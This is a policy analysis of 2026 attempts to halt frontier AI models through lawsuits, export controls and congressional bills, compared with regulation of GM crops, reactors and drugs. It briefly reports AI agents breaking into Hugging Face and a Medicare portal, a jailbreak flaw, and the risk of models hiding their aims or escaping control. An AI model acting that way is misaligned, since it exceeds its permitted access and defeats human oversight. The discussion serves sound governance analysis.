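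Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The motion covers the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists several statements by the company's leaders that Uthmeier quotes, including the condition for training models that Altman gave the UN Security Council. Paul Christiano, a new board member, had said there was "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

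These statements are stronger evidence of danger than a state could normally expect, but they don't show that OpenAI deceived anybody in Florida. That matters because Uthmeier's request for an injunction relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, although the lawsuit also includes claims for negligence, defective design and public nuisance. He argues that the act requires him to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, which he can do by showing that he will probably win.

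If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, the natural remedy is an order to stop misleading them. It is much less clear why a company that exaggerated the safety of one product should need permission to develop the next. Uthmeier would do better to argue that training dangerous models is itself an unfair practice, but reading a consumer protection statute that way would be a considerable step for a judge.

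An injunction's territorial reach is another obstacle. Under the provision Uthmeier cites, an injunction is "effective throughout the state". Such an order could keep Florida's children off ChatGPT, but it might not affect a training run in another state. A court can sometimes order a company to change what it does elsewhere, but OpenAI would no doubt argue that this statute doesn't allow it.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It resumed training three days after Uthmeier filed the motion. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request in late October without mentioning a ruling, and no decision was publicly known by early December.

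### Eight more states

Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the main accusation is that the chatbot is designed to be too agreeable and that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. The states say that OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about these dangers. They also allege a public nuisance, which means conduct that endangers the health or safety of a community.

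The states mostly want conventional remedies, including penalties, damages, clearer warnings and changes to ChatGPT, but some demands go much further. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Arkansas is asking its court to halt testing of advanced models "until adequate safeguards are implemented", as Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports.

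A complete halt to testing would prevent OpenAI from gathering the evidence it needed to end the halt, unless the court allowed tests in an isolated system with outside supervision.

OpenAI answered that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users, and that it would work with the states on industry-wide policies. The cases are at an early stage, and nothing suggests that any of the eight courts has granted an order yet. Their judges could reach different conclusions on similar facts. OpenAI could comply with different rulings on warnings or age limits, which it can vary from state to state. But it can't train a model one way for Arkansas and another for Idaho, so one state's order on training would in effect apply to everyone.

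### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and also quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

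California's Unfair Competition Law is in some ways suited to stopping a model. Its main remedy is an injunction, and private claimants can't recover damages under it. One test that California courts have used for an "unfair" practice weighs how useful the defendant's conduct is against how gravely it harms its victims. This test is close to the Hand formula, and it could favour the nonprofits when the potential harm is catastrophic.

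But a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a risk of future catastrophe has not yet caused anyone such a loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the practice, as long as it didn't spend them just on preparing the lawsuit. The nonprofits may be able to qualify this way.

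The claimants would then have to persuade a judge to decide whether a whole industry should go on developing its main product. California courts sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and this looks like an extreme example. Cost could also be a problem. A court that grants a private claimant a temporary injunction normally requires the claimant to provide security, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. Five of the largest AI developers could plausibly claim losses in the billions, which no nonprofit could cover.

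The nonprofits have one advantage over Florida. Four of the five companies are headquartered in California, so an order from a court there could apply to decisions their executives make in the state, wherever the computers are. In early December, three weeks into the case, the court had issued no reported decision.

### Five attempts compared

The table compares the two federal interventions with the three sets of lawsuits. For the lawsuits, it describes what would happen if the courts granted the most far-reaching orders requested.

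| | Who decides | Evidence | What stops | For how long | How the developer ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Reported jailbreak; unpublished government assessment | Foreign nationals' access; in practice, everyone's | 18 days | Gets a licence, or satisfies Commerce with fixes and promises |
| GPT-5.6 request, June 2026 | OpenAI formally; the White House in practice | Government tests | General release | 13 days | Completes tests and talks |
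| Florida motion | State judge, then an independent third party | Past incidents; OpenAI leaders' warnings | Development of new OpenAI models | While the case runs | Gets outside safeguards and approval |
| Eight states' suits | A judge in each state | Harm to users; misleading claims; past incidents | Self-improving models, or testing of advanced ones | Until OpenAI meets the condition | Shows alignment, or installs adequate safeguards |
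| Nonprofits' suit | Court in San Francisco | Includes company leaders' warnings | Most advanced models at five companies | No end date reported | No condition reported |

When a court or regulator enforces a duty of care, it identifies something the developer did badly, and the stop ends once the developer has fixed it. A prohibition applies however careful the developer has been. The narrower requests in Florida and the eight states clearly seek to enforce a duty of care, since OpenAI could comply by correcting its claims, keeping children off the service or changing how ChatGPT behaves.

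The export-control order was a prohibition in form, because Anthropic needed a licence whether or not it had been careless. In practice it worked more like a product recall, because officials complained about a particular flaw and Anthropic's attitude to it. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The company did fix it, and the models came back. But nobody published how much resistance to jailbreaks would have been enough, so other developers couldn't learn from the case what they had to do. The GPT-5.6 request amounted to prior approval without a legal basis, and it was even further from a duty of care, since nobody publicly accused OpenAI of doing anything wrong.

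Under Florida's main request, OpenAI would also need prior approval for every new model, including harmless ones, from a private body instead of an agency. The reported wording gives that body no standard to apply, so the order could have almost no effect or amount to a ban, depending on how strict the body is.

Arkansas's "adequate safeguards" sound much like reasonable care. A duty to show that self-improving models are aligned is closer to the reasonable assurance in the June 2024 text of SB 1047. Under that duty, OpenAI could take every known precaution and still have to stop.

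The nonprofits' suit comes closest to an outright prohibition. All five companies would have to stop, however well each had tested its models. That is hard to defend as a response to carelessness, but it would have one advantage over the other four attempts, which each applied to a single company and left its competitors free to continue.

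## When have safety duties in other industries become bans?

The two federal stops of 2026 each lasted less than three weeks, so they show little about how strict safety rules affect an industry over many years. Genetically modified crops, nuclear reactors and medicines have much longer records. Companies in all three industries had to satisfy regulators before going ahead, and critics accused the regulators of stopping what they were only supposed to check. The critics were right about crops and partly right about reactors, but they exaggerated about medicines.

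### Europe's moratorium on modified crops

In the 1990s a company needed approval to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop in the EU. If national governments disagreed about an application, approval generally required a qualified majority of their weighted votes. The law was not a ban. *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004), a European Commission memo reprinted by Times Higher Education, counts 18 approvals, including types of maize, soybean and oilseed rape.

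The EU stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. The following June, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Seven other governments said they would authorise nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment, according to eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). This is roughly the guarantee that critics wrongly thought SB 1047 required, and no applicant could provide it if it were taken literally.

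The five governments had enough votes to block approvals without changing the law. The Independent reported at the time that 11 applications were pending and that the Commission expected no approvals soon.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. European officials denied that any moratorium existed. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that one had run from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the US Trade Representative. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the panel called the moratorium general because it affected every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it.

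### What counts as undue delay?

WTO rules require governments to complete such approval procedures "without undue delay", which the panel took to mean without an unjustifiable loss of time. The reason for a delay mattered more than its length, according to *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007). A regulator could take as long as it reasonably needed to determine, with adequate confidence, whether a product met its requirements. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined. But it found none for a GM potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years, because the complainants hadn't shown that the time was unjustified.

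The panel rejected two possible excuses for the general moratorium. The first was that the existing law was inadequate and better rules were on the way. The panel answered that rules nobody had yet adopted were not requirements, and that the EU could have attached similar conditions to individual approvals. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that regulators may be cautious, but said that unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline" of the treaty. A regulator could still reach a decision when the science was incomplete, and that decision could presumably have been a refusal.

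European officials instead attributed each delay to a need for more information or to new scientific findings, according to Howse and Horn's *European Communities*. The paper itself describes the moratorium as a political decision and points to public distrust of both the science and the companies. The record mostly supports the paper's view. National governments invoked an emergency clause nine times to restrict GM products that the EU had already approved, and in every case the EU's scientific advisers found no new evidence to justify overturning the approval.

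The WTO panel never decided whether GM crops were safe. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* points out that the panel treated the moratorium as a matter of procedure, so it did not have to ask whether a ban would have been justified. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls this surprising because the moratorium amounted to a substantive ban on marketing all such products.

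Approvals had resumed in 2004, before the ruling. An application for a sweet maize called Bt11 shows how the Commission got past the deadlock. In December 2003 a committee of national representatives failed to reach a qualified majority for or against approval. The Commission then sent its proposal to the Council of ministers. If the Council did not act within three months, the Commission could decide alone, so a divided vote no longer meant an indefinite wait.

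An AI approval system could fail in the same way, because a regulator that distrusts the developers can stop a model by not deciding. The developers would also hold much of the evidence, as the seed companies did. A rule against undue delay would help a developer whose application sat untouched for political reasons. It would help much less if the regulator sincerely couldn't tell whether the model was safe, because the panel allowed regulators as much time as they reasonably needed to reach adequate confidence.

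GM crops were also much easier to assess than frontier models. Each application covered a particular plant and particular uses, and half of the 22 applications pending in January 2004 were only for import and processing, not for growing the crop in Europe. A frontier model has no fixed set of uses. Scientists could also test a GM crop on a small plot and destroy the plants if something went wrong, though pollen might still escape. A seed company might still find buyers for a maize variety after four years, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before then, so even a delay that ended in approval could amount to a ban on that model.

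### Why did the United States stop building reactors?

Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Of those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. These figures come from the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), in which the president blamed the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" with too little regard for the cost. The order directs the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for deciding on a new reactor and to make it harder for its staff to demand design changes during construction.

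Regulators' refusals alone don't explain the timing of the reactor cancellations. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The accident did make plants already under construction much slower and more expensive to build. These plants were about a third of the eventual US fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. The think tank AEI shows that their construction times rose to between 13 and 17 years. Their costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, before interest.

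Regulation was clearly one reason. The Cato Institute describes how builders had to redo finished work when the rules changed. It adds that some of the new rules came from experience, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), the most cited breakdown of these costs, found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the cost increase for a standard design between 1976 and 1987. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, since a badly managed project also needs more engineers and supervisors, but the Institute for Progress uses it to argue that growing regulation made plants expensive to build. A 1988 government report cited in the paper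 attributed rising costs to new safety rules, but also to builders' reactions to them, constantly changing designs, rework and low morale. The cost of the containment building, the structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the paper concludes that safety rules explain only part of that increase.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) tries to divide the blame more precisely. It compares two cost models from 1987, one for a well-run project that takes 72 months and one for a typical project that takes 98. Rework accounts for 47.7% of the extra cost, and the paper attributes 36.1% of that rework to the regulator. Together, these figures attribute about 17% of the overrun to the regulator through rework.

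The 17% figure depends heavily on Forsyth and colleagues' assumption that the regulator caused all rework from incomplete designs, although a company can also choose to start building too early. Both model plants also had to meet the safety rules of 1987, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of even the best-run project. The figure could therefore overstate regulation's share of the overrun and still understate what regulation cost the industry.

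International comparisons are just as contested. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects the costs of 349 reactors in several countries. The Breakthrough Institute, which helped produce the study, concludes that dramatic cost increases were specific to the United States. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argues that the study uses data selectively and leaves out interest costs.

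Interest adds most to a project's cost when the project is late. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 8% interest, compounded yearly, the interest comes to roughly $1.4 billion on a six-year project and $4.4 billion on a 15-year one. A regulator could therefore make a plant unaffordable by delaying it, without refusing it a licence.

In later years, though, companies didn't use most of the licences they received. From 2012 to 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors, but companies started building only four and finished two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle's licence took about four years to obtain, and construction took more than a decade. By 2020 Eash-Gates and colleagues put the plant's expected cost at $25 billion, up from $14 billion. At the other site, in South Carolina, the owners gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Cheap natural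 gas had meanwhile made new reactors a poor investment.

No study here measures how much of the long gap in construction was due to regulation. The evidence suggests that regulation was a large cause of the cost increases of the 1970s and 1980s, and a smaller cause of the failure to build after 2012. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that some supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation raised costs appreciably, while many opponents say it did.

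The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how a safety condition can become a ban. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency planning for the surrounding area a condition of an operating licence. Suffolk County, New York, decided that residents could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in a plan. The NRC licensed the plant anyway in 1989, but by then its owner had agreed with the state to close it. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. An AI developer could face the same problem if a law made release depend on the cooperation of an outside body that had no duty to cooperate.

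Kierans and colleagues studied four industries and consider nuclear power the most similar to frontier AI, because an accident in either could cost more than any company can pay. They also warn against equating paperwork with safety. Before the Fukushima disaster, Japanese operators went through formal compliance procedures but overlooked inconvenient risks.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker when it comes to measuring and controlling the danger. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and they can shut down a reactor while they investigate a fault. Developers have no comparable failure rates for a model's behaviour, and nobody can shut down a model whose weights are public. Reactor designs also change little over decades, so a regulator can learn from one plant before licensing the next. Changing the rules halfway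 through an AI project would do less damage if the project lasts months, but a fixed rule would also go out of date much sooner.

### Drug approval after 1962

American drug companies have had to prove their products safe before sale since 1938. Under the original law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, and the company had to provide "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that the drug worked.

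The 1962 drug law placed a heavy burden on companies, and the number of new drugs fell. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He blamed the law for essentially the whole decline. Critics pointed out that the number had already begun to fall before 1962, and suggested that chemists might have exhausted the easier discoveries.

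Comparing the United States with Britain, where rules were looser in the 1960s, helps to separate these explanations. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold anyway, American regulation roughly halved the productivity of research, which is a large effect but well short of what Peltzman claimed.

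Drugs also arrived later. In 1973 the physician William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", found that for every new drug available only in the United States, nearly four were available only in Britain. The delay harmed the health of patients who could have benefited from those drugs.

But some of the lost drugs would not have worked. The 1962 law also required the FDA to re-examine products approved since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had reviewed more than 3,400 of them and judged over 1,000 ineffective. A simple count of new drugs gives ineffective drugs the same weight as effective ones.

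The drug industry survived the 1962 standard, and the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. The standard was demanding, but companies could meet it because a controlled trial can show whether a drug works.

Slow reviews were a separate problem, which Congress addressed in 1992 by having companies pay user fees. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers and agreed to review-time targets. By 1997 it was supposed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. Congress's audit office later reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

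The FDA can meet its target for acting on a drug application by refusing it, and a drug doesn't go on sale just because the FDA misses the target. If a deadline in an AI law ended in automatic approval, it would favor the developer whenever the regulator hadn't decided in time. Even the FDA's targets, which don't trigger approval, may have harmed safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

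*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering a similar approval system for frontier AI, but only after governments have put several other measures in place. It notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. The agency can test each of those devices for its stated medical purpose, but customers might use a frontier model for tasks as different as writing a school essay and attacking a power grid.

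Drug trials also provide a kind of evidence that AI developers lack. A company first gives a drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, and often to thousands, and it can stop the trial if participants are harmed. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. AI developers can also expand access gradually, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but they can't measure the risk of catastrophe by counting catastrophes in a sample of users, because a single failure might harm millions of people who never agreed to take part.

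Delay is also a bigger problem for frontier AI developers than for drug companies. A drug company can sell the same molecule for decades, and since 1984 it has been able to recover some of the patent life it loses during testing and review. A 12-month review would take up most of a frontier model's useful life, and the developer would probably want to change the model before the review ended.

### When the Supreme Court said that "safe" isn't risk-free

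Some chemicals have no known safe dose, so regulating them raises the same question as regulating an AI model whose risk nobody can reduce to zero. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that any exposure to a carcinogen was dangerous and to set the lowest limit that industry could technically and economically achieve.

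The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He pointed out that people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one left workers exposed to a significant risk.

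Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions, provided that reputable science supported them. The decision delayed the limit of 1 part per million by several years but didn't prevent it, and OSHA adopted it after all in 1987, with a proper risk assessment.

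Congress can require zero risk if it says so clearly. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958 and a similar provision of 1960, the FDA could not approve food or colour additives that caused cancer in animals. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a cosmetic dye whose estimated lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 19 billion. The judges thought the risk trivial but held that the law made no exception for trivial risks. The safety rule therefore amounted to a ban on the dye, however careful the manufacturer was.

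The benzene decision interprets one workplace statute, so it wouldn't bind an AI regulator acting under a different law. Its reasoning would still help a developer argue that a duty to make models "safe" allows some risk. It would also help when evidence is scarce, because the agency had to show that the danger was significant before imposing the limit.

But Stevens's numbers are a poor guide to catastrophes, because they describe the risk to each exposed person. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 random Americans, each American's chance of dying in it is about 3 in a billion. That is close to the level Stevens dismissed, yet few people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster insignificant. AI regulators also lack the kind of evidence scientists had for benzene, whose danger could be estimated from workers who had developed leukaemia after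 known exposures. And the model regulators are assessing may no longer be in use by the time they finish.

### The coal mine and gross disproportion

British law puts the burden of proof on the employer instead. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the source of the gross disproportion test, the side of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 required mine owners to make such roads secure, but excused them if this was not reasonably practicable. The board argued that supporting the roads in all its mines would cost too much.

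The Court of Appeal rejected that way of posing the question because the roads were not all equally dangerous. The board had to compare the risk on this road with the money, time and trouble needed to secure it, and prove that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk, which it had not done.

The court put no number on "gross". Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive draws on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the suggested multiple was about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

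The rule didn't close Britain's coal mines, because owners could usually take some practicable precaution, such as installing more props. For the same reason, it would rarely ban an AI model unless withholding the model counted as a practicable precaution. But a developer would have to prove its defence, so missing evidence would count against the developer, not against the regulator as it did in the benzene case.

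A mine owner could inspect a particular road, knew from long experience how roofs and walls fail, and could close the road while workers propped it up. A developer can do the equivalent for a known jailbreak or a gap in its network. It is much harder to say what precaution would work for a model that may be hiding its aims, and one that works may fail on the model's successor a few months later.

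## Who could block a model under the proposals before Congress?

No federal statute clearly gives anyone the power to block a frontier model the way American regulators can refuse to license a reactor or approve a drug, which is why the Commerce Department relied on export controls to stop Fable 5. According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious proposals to change this by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and give the government blocking power, the legal authority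 to stop a model's release, use or further development.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, and Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own. The biggest difference between the proposals is that MONITOR would keep a model off the market until the government approved it, while Anthropic's draft would let a model stay on the market until a judge stopped it.

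| | FRONTIER (July) | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; the largest developers hire a licensed verifier | Undergo independent verification; no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before release | Meet government safety standards | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Test models, publish safety plans, undergo outside reviews |
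| Who tests | Developers and private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Disputed | Developers and registered outside evaluators |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal government | Federal government | Commerce Secretary | Federal government | Federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| What justifies a block | Imminent catastrophic risk | A dangerous model; exact test not reported | Lack of approval | Unacceptable danger | A model judged unsafe | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 casualties |
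| Burden of proof | Commerce Secretary | Not reported | Presumably the developer | Not reported | Not settled | Commerce |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Federal court | A court decides from the start |
| Start | Blocking power at once; most duties after a year or more | Not reported | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months | No published text | Not reported |

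### The July version of FRONTIER

The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor each year. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

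The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the Hand formula but is less strict. In the trillion-dollar example, a model worth $2 billion with a 0.1% chance of disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would pass even if the developer had left out the $60 million safeguard. Under the Hand formula, leaving out that safeguard would be negligent.

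A model that fails verification can still go on sale. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the response. Regulations might make some corrections compulsory, but the bill itself doesn't prohibit releasing a model with inadequate precautions.

Only the Commerce Secretary can block the model, by issuing an emergency order against its development, release or internal use:

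1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.

2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts at most 45 days. The order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any correction that would remove the risk.

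3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but can also choose the official who conducts the hearing.

4. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

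5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the model normally stays blocked in the meantime.

An order can be limited to part of what a developer does, such as giving certain customers access or running the model without a particular safeguard. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to 10 years. The government doesn't have to prove irreparable harm when it asks a court to enforce an order. Having to prove it is one of the main obstacles for the states suing OpenAI.

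This procedure would give developers much more information than Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic in June, but it would not necessarily get them into court sooner. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a stop as short as Fable 5's 18 days could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the catastrophe itself is years away or unlikely, so a Secretary could use the power quite early. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something more urgent, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

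The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might rule out informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. But this rule applies only when catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason, so an official who wanted to use export controls again could cite Chinese access to the technology instead.

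Supporters like the division of work between specialists and officials. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that licensed verifiers can adapt as the technology changes, while Commerce steps in only when the danger is imminent.

The main practical weakness is that Commerce might not learn of the danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, points out that only the licensed verifiers, who would cover roughly five companies, must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers would report incidents to a new under secretary, who would have no duty to pass the reports on, no power to demand documents and no money set aside for the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism in its title. The Secretary could block a model but would have no investigators,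 and so would depend heavily on what companies and their verifiers chose to report.

### What Trahan changed

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later.

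The revision would change states' power to block a model less than their power to require audits and reports. A state law that simply prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, as New York's first bill did, would arguably already have fallen outside the July bill's three areas. The revised bill would make it easier for a state to defend such a law.

The revision may have cost Trahan some support. Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. CCIA, a technology trade group, wants a single national standard, but a federal minimum would still leave companies with different rules in different states. Some safety advocates may also find the revised bill too weak, because Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

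### Approval before release under MONITOR

Schiff's bill would require government approval before an advanced model's release. Independent verification organisations would examine the model, as under the July FRONTIER Act. An unfavourable result would matter much more under Schiff's licensing system, because the government could stop the model by withholding permission, without having to justify stopping it as the FRONTIER Act requires.

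Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had already described the government's clearance of GPT-5.6 as formalising approval for public releases, although the White House insisted that no permission was required. A statute would at least make the requirement explicit and could give a company an official decision to challenge.

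As with any approval system, a cautious or understaffed regulator could keep a model off the market without deciding that it is dangerous. Customers would meanwhile go without useful tools, as OpenAI complained during the GPT-5.6 preview. Such a delay could be justified for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but it is harder to justify for one that merely exceeds a computing threshold.

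A licence to release also does nothing by itself about a model's behaviour inside the company, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

### Government testers under SAFE

The SAFE AI Act would deal with that problem by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three proposals.

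The sponsors also want to give the Secretary a separate emergency power. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a targeted authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", alongside civil penalties for violations. In the announcement, the sponsors promise due process but don't specify who would have to prove what, or how a developer could appeal.

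Maloy, the draft's only Republican sponsor, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. This suggests that developers would have to demonstrate that they meet the standards. How hard that would be depends on the standards, which nobody has written yet. A requirement to run certain tests and fix the faults they reveal would be a duty of care that most frontier developers could meet. If the standards instead required proof that a model would never try to escape human control, no developer could currently comply, and the standards would block models without an order from the Secretary.

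The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face. If this is strict liability, it would cover much smaller losses than the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm.

Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the act in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after developers had probably released several more generations of models. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government could stop a model but would have few of the act's tests and standards to help it decide when. Commerce could reduce the problem by relying on CAISI in the meantime.

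### A duty of care in the Senate

The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating comes closest to combining a duty of care with a power to prohibit. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from September that relied mostly on unnamed Senate aides. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

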